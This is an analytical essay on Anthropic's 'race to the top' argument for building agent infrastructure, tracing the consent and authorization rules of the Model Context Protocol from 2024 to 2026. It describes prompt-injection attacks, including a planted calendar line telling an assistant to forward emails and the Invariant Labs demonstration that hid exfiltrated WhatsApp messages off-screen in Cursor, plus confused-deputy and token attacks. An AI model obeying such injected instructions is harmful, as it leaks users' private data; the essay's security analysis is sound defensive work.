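# The argument that safety-focused AI labs should build agent infrastructure to set norms

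## The argument and what must be true for it to hold

AI companies now sell agents, which are AI models that take actions as well as answer questions. An agent needs connections to calendars, mailboxes, files and payment systems, and whoever designs those connections also writes the first rules about what an agent may do with them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and describes safety as the reason it exists, has built and given away a good deal of this connecting software. That choice is based on its older idea of a "race to the top", in which one company's safer practices press its rivals to match them. Applied to agents, the idea becomes an argument that a safety-focused lab should build the infrastructure early and in the open, because everyone who adopts it will adopt its rules too.

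### Agents, protocols and consent

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (April 2026) defines an agent as a model that directs its own process and tool use. The agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes or needs a person's input. Granados (2026), in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, writes that a model without tools can only suggest steps, so the user has to open the calendar and send the email.

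A protocol is an agreed format for the messages that programs exchange. Without one, the maker of an AI application has to build a custom connection to every calendar, mailbox and database. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that now oversees MCP, describes it as one shared contract that replaces those custom connections.

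Suppose a user types "put lunch with Maria in my calendar for Thursday and invite her" into an application. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), that application is called the host. The MCP documentation gives Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, as an example. The host reaches the calendar through a server, a program that offers tools or data and can run on the user's computer or a remote machine. A client inside the host maintains the connection to that server. The server might offer a tool like the one in MCP's *Server concepts*, which creates a calendar event from a title, a start date and an end date. The model chooses the tool and fills in the details, the client sends the request, and the server creates the event and returns a result. The model reads the result and moves on to Maria's invitation.

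A consent rule requires a person to agree before an agent sees data or takes an action. In its own applications, Anthropic lets users set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". A user can, for example, let Claude read a calendar freely but require it to ask before sending an invitation. A default is what the product does if nobody changes a setting. According to Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (August 2025), Claude Code starts with read-only permission and must ask before it modifies code or systems.

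Rules also need an enforcement point, meaning a party or piece of software that can refuse those who ignore them. In MCP, the host is the enforcement point for consent. The first version of the Model Context Protocol (2024) and its 2026 draft both list enforcing "security policies and consent requirements" among the host's tasks. So the user sees a question about Maria's invitation only if the company that built the host included one, and Anthropic's rivals build their own hosts.

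Consent matters more because of an attack called prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in content that an agent will read. A stranger's calendar entry might contain a line, never seen by the user, that tells the assistant to forward the user's last ten emails. In a submission on agent security to the US standards agency NIST, Anthropic (2026) said that an agent cannot reliably tell a tool's legitimate output from instructions hidden inside it. A host that asks the user before it sends mail at least gives them a chance to notice the attack.

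### The race to the top

The phrase comes from Anthropic's account of its own purpose. Perrigo reports in *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 profile for TIME magazine, that the company finished training its first Claude chatbot in the summer of 2022, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, held it back for fear of setting off a race. About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. Amodei then decided to compete in a way that would lead other companies to follow Anthropic's example. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged not to release models above certain levels of capability without adequate safeguards. It hoped that competitors would make similar promises and that governments would later write them into law.

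Amodei explained the problem to Perrigo with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but if both do, they end up worse off than if they had cooperated. On this view, the AI market rewards companies that take risks and punishes those that hold back. Anthropic wants to change the payoffs so that the careful choice is also the profitable one. Jack Clark, a co-founder who runs its policy work, said the company's essential bet is that "a safer technology makes more money".

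In November 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Amodei gave his most concrete account of how one company's caution could change another's incentives. Anthropic had set up an early team on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, although the work had no commercial use for years. Researchers joined Anthropic because of this work, and Amodei asked them to explain that to the companies they had turned down. Those companies then started interpretability teams too. He said some rivals had found the work inspiring and some were afraid of looking less responsible. Once rivals copy the work, Anthropic loses its advantage and has to invent something new, which Amodei regards as the system working. The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is Amodei's own recollection, which credits his company, and rivals that could not explain their models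 had their own reasons to hire interpretability researchers.

The strongest version of the argument is in *Building Anthropic*, a recorded conversation among the co-founders that Anthropic published. Amodei argues that if a company can lead the industry and still do things safely, "the gravitational pull you exert is so great" that others have an incentive to do the same. He says this pull works through regulation, recruitment and customers' views. One of the founders compares it to seat belts, which Anthropic would build and everyone else could copy. They also call the strategy a bet that could go wrong. And they insist that a lab that declines to build the technology has no such influence, because it has not shown that anyone can be safe and competitive at once. The argument therefore depends on the lab's commercial success.

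In March 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei described Anthropic's record more modestly. He said Anthropic had often led and caused others to follow, but "Not always", and that it had sometimes followed them. That August, Fortune (2025) reported him contrasting the race to the top with a "race to the bottom", in which companies release products as fast as they can without minding the risks. In a post on the third version of its scaling policy, Anthropic (2026) defined the race to the top as one in which companies have an incentive to improve their safeguards rather than weaken them.

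### From models to agent infrastructure

Most of these examples concern how a company trains, studies or releases a model. With agents, Anthropic began to apply the same reasoning to the software around the model. It published its August 2025 framework hoping it would "help establish emerging standards". *Trustworthy agents in practice* later set out the reasoning more fully, giving two reasons for making MCP an open standard. First, an open protocol lets developers design security into the infrastructure once, instead of having it "patched together one deployment at a time". Second, if nobody owns the connections, companies have to compete on the quality and safety of their agents. By then Anthropic had donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects.

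A month earlier, Anthropic had made the point about rivalry to NIST in nearly the same terms. It wrote that open protocols leave companies competing on "the quality of their models and the safety of their products" rather than on the proprietary integrations they control, and that without them a few gatekeepers could capture the market for tools. Anthropic also used the phrase "race to the top" in the submission, but for the narrower idea that shared tests of agent security would make improvements visible and comparable, so that buyers could reward them. The whole argument depends on customers being able to tell which agent is safer, and in April Anthropic acknowledged that there was still no rigorous, standardised way to compare agents' resistance to prompt injection.

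In its submission, sixteen months after MCP's release, Anthropic told NIST that market incentives broadly favour security, since large companies and regulated industries want guarantees before they hand agents sensitive work. But it also said the market for agent tools rewards "shipping fast and connecting broadly", with no shared baseline for what counts as secure enough. It listed connections that accept untrusted input without checking it, and configurations that grant far more access than a task needs. Even if an open protocol can spread safety conventions to its adopters, MCP had not yet spread enough of them to prevent these problems.

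The two documents are also hard to reconcile on how much of safety can be designed in advance. In April the attraction of an open protocol was that developers could design security in once. In March Anthropic had written that conventions for using a technology safely form "through accumulated experience rather than upfront design", and gave the example of credit card numbers, which people learned over years not to put in the body of an email. The two statements are compatible up to a point, because engineers can settle a message format or a login procedure in advance, while judgement about which tools deserve trust grows with use. Consent depends on both design and experience. A designer can make the question about Maria's invitation appear, but whether the user reads it before clicking depends on habit.

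### Writing a rule, getting it copied, getting it followed

"Setting a norm" can mean three things. A lab can write a rule, such as a line in a specification that hosts should ask the user before an agent acts. It can get the rule copied, so that another company repeats it in its own documents or builds the question into its own host. Or it can get the rule followed, so that the question appears before Maria's invitation goes out and the invitation isn't sent if the user answers no. The seat-belt comparison covers only the first two, because carmakers can copy one another's belts without passengers wearing them.

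Nearly all the evidence in Amodei's statements is about rivals copying Anthropic by setting up interpretability teams or publishing safety policies. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, argues in *Don't rely on a race to the top* that creating pressure to be safer is different from making sure that nobody acts unsafely. He calls the second task the "adoption problem". Meta published its own safety framework 17 months after Anthropic's. Adler grants that, as far as he knows, Anthropic has not claimed that the race is enough by itself.

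Even a rule that every host obeys can fail when users are asked to approve actions. An agent may take hundreds of actions in a session, and Anthropic warned NIST of "consent fatigue", in which users grow so used to approval prompts that they click through them. Its research on Claude Code found that experienced users let actions through automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupted the agent more often. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent, not a decrease in oversight. That seems fair for a programmer watching an agent write code, but it is less obviously true of someone whose assistant is sending invitations while they are in a meeting.

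### The five premises

Anthropic has not set out its case for agent infrastructure as a chain of premises. Reconstructed from its statements, the case needs all of the following:

1. Agents are coming anyway.
2. Early conventions last.
3. A safety-focused lab writes safer conventions than others would.
4. Rivals adopt those conventions along with the tooling.
5. The safety gained outweighs the harm of faster or wider agent use.

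Premise 1 has some support from 2022, when Anthropic held back a chatbot and another company released one within months. Better evidence would be several companies building capable agents, with their own means of connecting them, before MCP existed or without using it. A jump in agent use that depended on Anthropic's tooling would count against the premise. Anthropic's boast to NIST that the industry took up MCP within months, at a pace "no formal standards process could match", also counts against the argument. "Anyway" can mean that agents would have arrived eventually, or that they would have arrived just as fast. The argument needs something close to the second meaning, because the more MCP sped up their arrival, the less of the resulting risk Anthropic can call inevitable.

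Premise 2 gives labs a reason to hurry, because a lab loses little by waiting if companies can add safety later without much difficulty. Cases where an early rule or default survived long after people had reason to change it support the premise, and cases where an industry easily replaced a bad convention weaken it. Anthropic warned NIST that prescriptive policy could fix "specific design patterns" before anyone knows which work best, so it believes early choices can be hard to undo. But the same worry applies to a protocol that one company designs early and the industry adopts within months. If that protocol lacks protections, the omission can last as long as protections would have, so a case where an early standard stayed insecure would support premise 2 but weaken the argument as a whole.

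One can test premise 3 by comparing the safety-focused lab's texts and products with those of other companies, to see whether the lab required something that others left optional or left out, and whether it chose cautious defaults where looser ones would have won more users. The premise fails if outsiders had to add basic protections after release, or if the lab weakened its rules to make adoption easier. Good intentions are not enough to establish the premise, particularly if Anthropic is right that safe conventions come from experience, because the first lab to move has the least experience to draw on.

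The argument depends most on premise 4, which combines two different mechanisms. In the race to the top, rivals copy a safety practice because recruits, customers or regulators reward it. With a protocol, they may adopt the tooling simply because it gives their products access to thousands of services, and they take on the safety rules only if they cannot adopt the tooling without them. Rivals would find it hard to drop a rule built into the message format, but easy to drop a consent rule that each host must enforce for itself. The best evidence for premise 4 would therefore be rivals' hosts that now ask for consent by default in the way MCP prescribes and did not do so before. Evidence against it would include rivals that adopted the message format but dropped the consent requests. It would also include rivals that already had equivalent rules of their own, because Anthropic's example would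 not have changed what they did.

Who writes a norm may also affect whether others adopt it. In *Building Anthropic*, one of the founders recalls thinking that a third party should design the scaling policy, because other companies would be less likely to adopt a competitor's rule. Giving MCP to a foundation fits that reasoning. Dubach's 2026 essay *Two Anthropics* argues that rivals have less incentive to copy Anthropic as it becomes a credible competitor, which would make its influence greatest when it was small. A lab can also influence others to lower their standards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, raises the concern that other companies would use Anthropic's 2026 changes to its scaling policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

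That leaves premise 5, which requires total harm to be lower with Anthropic's tooling than without it. Total harm is the number of actions agents take multiplied by the average harm per action. Good consent rules lower the harm per action. Tooling that makes agents easier to connect increases the number of actions, and it may also increase the harm per action because, as Anthropic points out, a successful attacker can do more with an agent that has more tools. If the rules halved the harm per action but the tooling tripled the number of actions, total harm would rise by half.

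Nobody can observe the world without MCP, so any estimate of N₀ and h₀ is partly guesswork and depends heavily on premise 1. Some findings would still change the estimate. If hosts that enforce consent suffered fewer successful attacks than hosts that do not, and the two groups did similar work, that would suggest that h had fallen. A wave of incidents through connections that developers built only because MCP made them easy would suggest that MCP had increased harm. A defender of the tooling could reply that agents do enough good to justify some additional harm. That may well be true, but it is an argument for agents in general, and a lab with no interest in safety could use it equally well.

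## The consent rules in the first Model Context Protocol specification

Anthropic released MCP on 25 November 2024 with an announcement aimed at software developers. *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* describes how fragmented integrations cut even the best models off from the data people worked with. It presents the protocol as a way to help models "produce better, more relevant responses". Anthropic released the specification with code libraries for using it, support in the Claude desktop app for servers running on the user's own machine, and ready-made servers for services such as Google Drive, Slack and GitHub. The announcement uses the word "secure" once, to describe "secure, two-way connections" between data and AI tools. It does not mention user consent or present the protocol as a way to set safety norms.

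MCP's creators, the Anthropic engineers David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers, gave a similar account in an April 2025 podcast, Latent Space's *The Creators of Model Context Protocol*. Soria Parra had grown tired of copying text back and forth between the Claude app and a code editor. Connecting 10 applications to 100 services takes 1,000 custom connectors. With a shared protocol, each application and each service needs only one, for a total of 110. The creators said that the project was "not part of a big strategy" and that people at Anthropic cared about connecting models to the outside world safely.

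By April 2026 Anthropic was saying that it had made MCP an open standard so that developers could design security into the infrastructure once. The earlier statements give little support to that explanation, and they count against treating MCP as a planned attempt to set norms. But they don't show that Anthropic invented the safety reason afterwards. A launch post for developers would naturally lead with convenience, and the specification released with it contained consent rules, so somebody had already thought about consent. Motive has little bearing on whether the rules were safer than others would have written (premise 3) or whether rivals adopted them (premise 4), and the wording of the rules matters more for both questions.

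### The four principles

The first version of the specification is dated 5 November 2024. Its main page, the Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2024), has a security section that warns of "arbitrary data access and code execution paths" and sets out four principles.

Under the first principle, user consent and control, users must understand and agree to everything an agent reads or does, and they must keep control over what they share. The second, data privacy, requires hosts to get explicit consent before they expose a user's data to a server or pass data from servers elsewhere. Under the third, tool safety, host makers should treat every tool as a program that might do anything, and "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool".

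The fourth principle covers sampling. Normally the user's application sends requests to the server, but in sampling the server requests text from the user's model. A calendar server could, for example, have the model summarise a week of meetings without the server's maker paying for a model. The danger is that a stranger's server can send its own instructions to the user's model. Users must therefore approve every sampling request, and they should control whether sampling happens at all, what prompt the model receives and how much of the answer the server sees.

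Taken literally, the consent rules are strict. A host that followed them would ask the user before letting the calendar server see anything private, and again before creating the lunch with Maria. But the rules leave open whether one approval can cover every later use of the same tool, as "always allow" does in Anthropic's own applications. Software also cannot verify that a user has understood a request.

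### Capital letters

Internet specifications give a few words special meanings. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997) defines MUST as an absolute requirement and SHOULD as a weaker one, which a developer may depart from for good reason after weighing the full implications. A 2017 update by Barry Leiba clarified that the words have these meanings only in capitals, and Anthropic adopted that convention on the first page of the MCP specification.

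Every "must" in the four principles is in lower case. The security section has one capitalised key word, in the statement that because "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level", developers SHOULD build "robust consent and authorization flows" into their applications, implement access controls and clearly document the risks.

Under Leiba's update, uncapitalised key words keep their ordinary English meaning, and a text can state requirements without using them, so a company whose host never asks the user anything is plainly ignoring what Anthropic wrote. But the company can say that it has broken no absolute requirement to ask, because the specification never states one in capitals.

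The detailed pages set weaker consent rules than the main page. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2024), a "human in the loop" SHOULD always be able to refuse a tool call, and applications SHOULD show confirmation prompts. Further down the same page, clients SHOULD ask for confirmation "on sensitive operations". The main page requires consent for any tool, but a developer following the tools page could reasonably conclude that only sensitive actions need it, and that the developer decides which actions are sensitive. The main page also requires hosts to obtain consent before they expose any user data, but in the full text of the Model Context Protocol (2024), clients SHOULD ask users before telling a server which folders on their computer it may work in.

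Anthropic used SHOULD for the consent rules, which makes them a recommendation to the makers of hosts, but it placed absolute requirements on the makers of servers. On the tools page, Anthropic specified that servers MUST validate all the inputs they receive, control access, limit how often clients can call a tool, and clean up their outputs. The protocol can't check these requirements either, because a client can't see whether a server meets them, just as a server can't see the user's screen. The protocol's inability to check consent therefore doesn't by itself explain why Anthropic chose SHOULD.

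Bradner's guidance offers some support for both MUST and SHOULD. It reserves MUST for what programs need in order to work together, or for limiting behaviour that could cause harm. Two programs can exchange messages without the user's agreement, which favours SHOULD. But Anthropic described tools as arbitrary code execution, and running such code without permission could surely cause harm. Bradner also warned against using the key words to impose a particular method where interoperability does not need it. Anthropic could have respected that by making consent a MUST and letting each company decide how to ask for it.

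The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, quoted the specification's passage about a human in the loop and suggested "treating those SHOULDs as if they were MUSTs". The protocol's July 2026 revision still used SHOULD in that passage.

### One tool call, step by step

The messages show what the protocol can and cannot detect. Suppose again that a user asks to schedule lunch with Maria on Thursday and the calendar server runs under the 2024 rules.

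| Step | What happens | What can produce an error | Does missing consent produce one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Connection | Client and server agree on a version of the protocol and declare the features they support | No shared version | No. The standard list of features has no entry for asking the user |
| 2. Listing | The client requests the server's tools, and the server returns each tool's name, description and expected inputs | A request in the wrong format | No |
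| 3. Choice | The model picks the calendar tool and fills in the title and times | Nothing, because this happens inside the host | No |
| 4. Question | The host asks the user, or doesn't | Nothing, because no message passes to the server | No |
| 5. Call | The client sends the server the tool's name and the inputs | An unknown tool or invalid inputs | No. The message has no field for consent |
| 6. Action | The server creates the event and returns the result, which the client passes to the model | A failure in the calendar service | No |

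The server returns an error if the model misspells the tool's name, but it still adds the event to the calendar if the host never asks the user for approval. It can't identify and refuse unapproved calls, because it receives the same message whether the user read the request and agreed, clicked without reading, or never saw it. The tools page's diagram of a call shows the model, the client and the server, but not the user.

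In the diagram in the Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2024), the user reviews the server's sampling request before the model receives it, and the model's answer before the server does. The page also has a sample error for when the user refuses. This is partly for a practical reason, since the server is waiting for a reply and the host has to signal that none is coming. If a user refuses a tool call, the host can simply not send it. Approval of sampling requests is still only recommended (a SHOULD), and a host that approved every request automatically would produce the same successful replies as one that asked the user.

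Anthropic's later descriptions of MCP fit this design poorly. In August 2025 Anthropic wrote that the protocol "includes controls" that let users allow or block particular tools, but the 2024 text only recommends that host makers build such controls. Nobody can design consent into this infrastructure "once", because each company has to write step 4 itself. In Stack Overflow's *No need for Ctrl+C when you have MCP* (2026), Soria Parra acknowledged a related omission. The designers "just did not foresee" that servers would need a way to make a host ask the user a question instead of letting the model answer it, and they had to add one later.

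### Reasons for the design, and objections

The best argument for leaving consent to the host is that a protocol carries messages between programs and has no access to the screen. Soria Parra made a similar point about trust, saying that HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages, does not indicate which sites are honest "because it cannot". If Anthropic had added a field to each tool call stating that the user had approved it, the host would have filled in that field, and a careless host could have written "yes" every time.

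Even when a host asks for consent, users might not see what they are approving. Willison describes a demonstration by Invariant Labs in which a user had connected an AI application to both WhatsApp and a malicious server. The server first offered a harmless-looking tool that supplied a fact of the day. It later replaced the tool's description with hidden instructions for the model to redirect the user's next WhatsApp message to an attacker and attach the user's earlier messages. The host, a code editor called Cursor, asked for approval and showed the message. But the attacker had put a long run of spaces before the stolen text, which pushed it off the edge of the window, and Cursor hid the scrollbar, so the user saw "Hi!" and a button to run the tool. Requiring consent with a capitalised MUST would not have prevented this, and Willison says such weaknesses arise whenever a model with tools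 reads untrusted text, with or without MCP.

A consent field would still have been of some use, because a host that never asked the user for consent would have had to send a false statement, and a company investigating an incident would have had a record to check.

The other argument is that simple protocols attract adopters. The Model Context Protocol's first design principle is that "Servers should be extremely easy to build", and its creators told Latent Space that a developer could have a basic server working in half an hour, often with 100 to 200 lines of code. They also wanted the makers of AI applications to decide how features appeared to users, since those companies want their products to be distinctive. Requiring particular approval screens might have discouraged them from adopting the protocol, and it can't spread consent rules without being adopted. Frequent approval requests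 also burden users. Anthropic (2026) told NIST that if every action needs approval, the person "might as well do the task directly".

Simplicity explains less of the softer wording than it seems to, though. It is mainly a reason to require little of servers, and consent is the host's responsibility, so a capitalised MUST for hosts would not have added any code to servers. The extra work would have fallen on the companies that make AI applications, including the rivals whose adoption premise 4 depends on. If softer wording helped to persuade those rivals, it did so by making it easier to adopt the protocol without following the safety rule.

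Critics have focused on what the first version left out. In *The risks in the protocol connecting AI to the digital world*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Olvera (2025) argues that Anthropic built MCP to connect its desktop app to local files and simple tools, and that the protocol then outgrew this narrow design. The main example is authentication, the check that whoever asks for an account's data is entitled to it. The 2024 specification had no standard method for this and left clients and servers to arrange their own. Samuel Colvin, a volunteer maintainer of MCP's Python code, told Olvera, "We could have been more deliberate about designing an authentication system". He added that many servers were late in adopting the system that followed, but that MCP was moving very fast compared with most protocols.

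Leaving out authentication was easy to defend at launch. Willison (2024), in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, noted that the only way to try MCP was to run servers on one's own computer, after editing a configuration file by hand. Someone who does that has deliberately chosen the server, and, as Soria Parra told Stack Overflow, a program on the user's machine already has full access to it. But Soria Parra also said the team had anticipated remote connections. The first specification already described how to reach servers over the internet, and the announcement said tools for deploying remote servers would come soon. Anthropic could therefore have foreseen the need for authentication, even if it could not have foreseen the scale of adoption, but it published a design for remote servers before it had a standard way to control access to them.

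Olvera's article also discusses the difficulty of tracing responsibility. Jason Keirstead of the cybersecurity company Simbian describes a firm with 100,000 employees, all using AI agents that connect to many internal systems, and calls the result "a total disaster" for working out who did what. The consent rules add to that difficulty. The tools page recommends that clients log tool use, but that too is a SHOULD, and the call itself contains no record of approval. If an agent deletes a customer's records, the server's copy of the messages can show which tool the client called and with what inputs, but not whether anyone approved the call.

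## How the protocol's security rules changed from 2025 to 2026

Authentication was the first of these gaps that MCP's maintainers tried to close. They published four revisions of the specification between March 2025 and July 2026, and each changed how a server determines who is asking for data and what they may have. *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) describes a consistent move from improvised logins towards formal standards. The rules about asking the user before an agent acts barely changed over the same period.

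### How OAuth works in MCP

The maintainers built the new rules on OAuth, the web's common method for letting one service act on a user's account at another within stated limits. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the steps. When an AI application first tries to reach a user's calendar server, for example, the server refuses the request and points the application to an authorization server, which the calendar company might run itself. The application opens a page there in the user's browser, where the user logs in and agrees to certain permissions (called scopes), such as reading events. The authorization server then issues an access token, a string of characters that the application attaches to every later request to show that it has those permissions.

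This arrangement is enforced outside the host, unlike the approval prompts in the 2024 specification. A host can skip a prompt, but it can't issue itself a token, and the calendar server can reject any client without one. However, the user's approval is broader. A token that lets an agent create events covers a lunch with Maria as well as four hundred invitations to strangers, and OAuth has no step for asking the user about each one.

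### March and June 2025: logins and tokens

The 2024 specification left each developer to arrange access on their own. According to the Model Context Protocol (2025) changelog, the revision of 26 March 2025 added a "comprehensive authorization framework" based on OAuth 2.1. An early Model Context Protocol draft required implementations to use OAuth 2.1 but made authorization itself optional, so the requirement applied only to developers who chose to implement authorization.

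The March revision also introduced tool annotations, labels such as "read-only" or "destructive" that a server puts on its own tools. A host could use them to decide when to ask the user for approval. But a malicious server can label a tool that deletes files as read-only, so clients MUST treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, according to the current Model Context Protocol tools page.

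After the revision of 18 June 2025, MCP servers no longer had to issue tokens or handle user logins, because a separate authorization server would do both (Parecki, 2025). Someone who writes a small calendar connector can therefore rely on a login system that a specialist team already maintains.

That revision also tied each token to one server. Anyone who holds a token can use it, so a malicious server that obtained a token for the user's calendar could use it to access the calendar. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025) for June lists the remedy, which requires clients to state which server they want a token for. In the current text, servers MUST check that each token was issued for them and MUST NOT accept or pass on any other. The ban covers "token passthrough", in which a server forwards a token meant for another service.

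The maintainers banned passthrough partly for record-keeping reasons. Their Model Context Protocol security guidance, first published with the June revision, warns that passthrough can make requests in a service's logs appear to come from the wrong source. The ban therefore makes it easier to work out who did what in a firm with many agents, a problem Jason Keirstead raised. The logs still can't show whether the user approved a particular action.

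### The confused deputy

OAuth also created new ways for developers to get consent wrong. One is the confused deputy problem, in which someone with little authority tricks a program into using its greater authority on their behalf. In MCP, that program can be a proxy server that connects many AI applications to one outside service.

Suppose such a proxy connects AI applications to the calendar company under a single identity. When a user approves access for one application, the calendar company records that the user has approved the proxy. Later, an attacker registers an application with the same proxy and gets the user to follow a link. Because the proxy is already approved, the calendar company shows no consent page, and the attacker's application gains access that the user never gave it.

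The user did consent, but to a different application, so the guidance adds a second consent page. The proxy MUST keep a list of the applications each user has approved. Before it forwards a request from a new application, it MUST show the user the application's name, the permissions it requests and the address that will receive the access. So the maintainers were willing to make consent rules mandatory. This rule applies when an application connects, and it binds the proxy, which can refuse the connection.

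### November 2025: wider access and new servers

A token can also carry too many permissions. The guidance describes clients that request every permission a server offers up front, so anyone who steals the token gets them all. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025) for 25 November lists a remedy called incremental scope consent. An agent might start with a token that only lets it read events. When it tries to invite Maria, the server refuses and names the missing permission. The client then sends the user back to the authorization server to approve it.

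Most of this is recommended. Servers SHOULD name the missing permission, and clients acting for a user SHOULD go back and ask for it. If a server gives no guidance at the start, the client requests every permission the server advertises. The maintainers defend this fallback by arguing that a general-purpose client can't judge which permissions it needs, but the user can decide on the consent page. They also warn in their guidance that users decline requests that list too many permissions.

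The November revision also changed how applications identify themselves. Until then, an application could register automatically with each authorization server it connected to, a method called Dynamic Client Registration. With Client ID Metadata Documents, the application gives a web address where its maker has published its name and details, and the authorization server can refuse any address it doesn't trust. The maintainers recommended this method but did not require it. It works less well for applications on the user's computer, because control of a web address doesn't prove which program on that computer sent the request.

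The clearest change to consent came from a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP), the project's form for suggesting changes. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (SEP-1024; Delimarsky, 2025) dealt with AI applications that offered to install local servers with one click. Installing a server means running a command on the user's computer, and some applications could run it without showing it to the user. Under the 2024 principles, users already had to understand and agree to everything an agent does, but the specification had no explicit rule for installation.

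SEP-1024 turned that principle into a requirement for clients. Before running the command, a client MUST show it in full, warn that it may be dangerous, let the user cancel, and wait for the user's approval. Showing the whole command guards against the kind of trick Invariant Labs demonstrated in Cursor, where the stolen text lay beyond the edge of the window. For ordinary tool calls, showing the user the inputs is still only a recommendation (SHOULD).

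Delimarsky mentions that Cursor and Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code, already had dialogs for this purpose. Here the specification generalised what other companies' products were doing, which is the reverse of the influence that premise 4 needs. The case also weakens a defence of the 2024 wording. The maintainers wrote MUST even though no server can tell whether a client has complied, as SEP-1024 does not change the messages between them.

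Delimarsky lists the remaining risks: users may approve a malicious command, attackers may disguise one, and a client's dialog may be badly built. A company might also dispute how far the rule binds it. The proposal has final status on the project's standards track, but the detailed requirements are on the security guidance page, which the July 2026 specification links to as a tutorial.

### July 2026: issuer checks and questions from servers

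By the time of the 28 July 2026 revision, developers were downloading MCP's software development kits more than 400 million times a month, four times as often as at the start of the year, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). The maintainers designed the revision mainly to help servers handle that traffic. They removed sessions so that any copy of a server can answer any request, and they also tightened the authorization rules.

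One of the new rules deals with mix-ups between authorization servers. An AI application may use dozens of these servers, and an attacker who runs one can try to trick the application into sending it a login code issued by an honest one. To prevent this, each authorization server names itself in its reply, and the client compares that name with the one it expected. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release post states that clients must make this check. The full rule is weaker, because authorization servers SHOULD name themselves but don't have to. If a server neither names itself nor advertises that it will, the client proceeds without the check. The maintainers expect to require the name in a later version. Under a separate rule, clients already MUST NOT reuse the credentials from one authorization server at another.

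Another change affects consent more directly. In June 2025 the maintainers added elicitation, which lets a server ask the user a question through the host. Earlier versions recommended that servers do this only while handling a request from the client. The Model Context Protocol release-candidate post explains that this is now a requirement, so that every question traces back to something the user or their agent started. Under the new message format, which supports this rule, the server no longer sends questions on its own initiative. It responds to the client's request with a notice that it needs more input, such as confirmation that it should delete three files, and the client repeats the request with the answer attached.

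This gives server makers a way to hold back an action, which the 2024 message sequence lacked. The calendar server could hold Maria's invitation until it received a yes. In the release post, Inian Parameshwaran, head of product at the database company Supabase, says its tools will be able to confirm the cost of a new project, or a query that would delete data, before acting. But requesting confirmation is optional for the server, and a carelessly built host could still answer on the user's behalf.

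In November 2025 the maintainers extended sampling, the feature with the most detailed consent procedure in the 2024 text, to let the user's model call tools. Eight months later the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) listed sampling as deprecated, so it still works but new products should not adopt it. Developers who want text from a model should instead connect directly to a model provider, which removes a route by which a stranger's server could send instructions to the user's model. The part of the protocol where user review was most visible will therefore matter less over time.

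The maintainers also adopted a policy of waiting at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it. Companies need that time to rewrite their software. Dynamic Client Registration, one of the conditions for the confused-deputy attack described above, is now deprecated but still available to authorization servers that don't support its replacement. The delay supports premise 2 but is also awkward for the argument, because a weak early convention can stay in use after the decision to replace it.

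Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, takes a less favourable view of the July revision. Kale, who has spent two years connecting agents to business systems through MCP, argues that it shifts enforcement from the protocol to companies' own endpoints and developers. For example, the revision removes sessions, so a server that needs to remember something between requests, such as the contents of a shopping basket, now gives the model a reference number to pass back later. If the server has no login, anyone who obtains the number can use the basket. Under the security guidance, servers MUST NOT treat possession of the number as proof of identity, but each server's developer has to write the identity check.

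### Consent to each action

The Model Context Protocol's four consent principles changed little through the first three revisions. The November 2025 overview still had every "must" in lower case. The July 2026 tools page keeps the same SHOULDs on approving tool calls as the November 2025 page, and both pages state that the protocol does not require any particular way of involving the user.

Authorization is also still OPTIONAL in the July 2026 text, as it was in the November version, the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025). If a developer includes authorization on a server that clients reach over the web, the implementation SHOULD follow the protocol's rules, which contain the MUSTs about tokens. Some of this freedom is reasonable, since a public weather server has no accounts to protect and a program on the user's own computer can get its credentials from that computer. But the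 exemption isn't limited to such cases, so a company can put a server of private records online without any login and without breaking any absolute requirement to have one.

MCP's OAuth framework of March 2025 standardised how callers prove who they are. Dhamsania's article lists the framework in its own table, so it overstates the problem when it says MCP never set such a standard. A more accurate criticism is that developers may ignore the standard. The following table shows the main rules as of the July revision and who can enforce them.

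| Rule | Wording | Who can refuse if someone breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| A token must be for the server that receives it | MUST, if the server uses authorization | The server |
| A client asks for wider permissions when it needs them | SHOULD | The server and the authorization server |
| A proxy asks the user before connecting a new application | MUST, in the security guidance | The proxy itself |
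| A server questions the user only during a client's request | Required | The client, which no longer has to accept questions at other times |
| A host shows the command before a one-click installation | MUST, in SEP-1024 and the security guidance | Only the host |
| A host asks the user before a tool call | SHOULD | Only the host |

The protocol's rules about identity and tokens became stricter, and most of them can be enforced outside the host. The rules about consent to each action have not changed since 2024. SEP-1024 is an exception to this pattern because it binds the host on a matter that nobody else can check, which makes the lack of change on consent harder to excuse.

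The best reason to treat tool calls differently is that a user installs a server only once, while a prompt for every tool call would soon produce the consent fatigue Anthropic described to NIST. That is a good argument against making prompts a MUST for every call, but a weaker one against making them a MUST for deleting files or sending money. Even the narrower rule would need a reliable way to identify dangerous tools, and hosts can't rely on labels from unknown servers.

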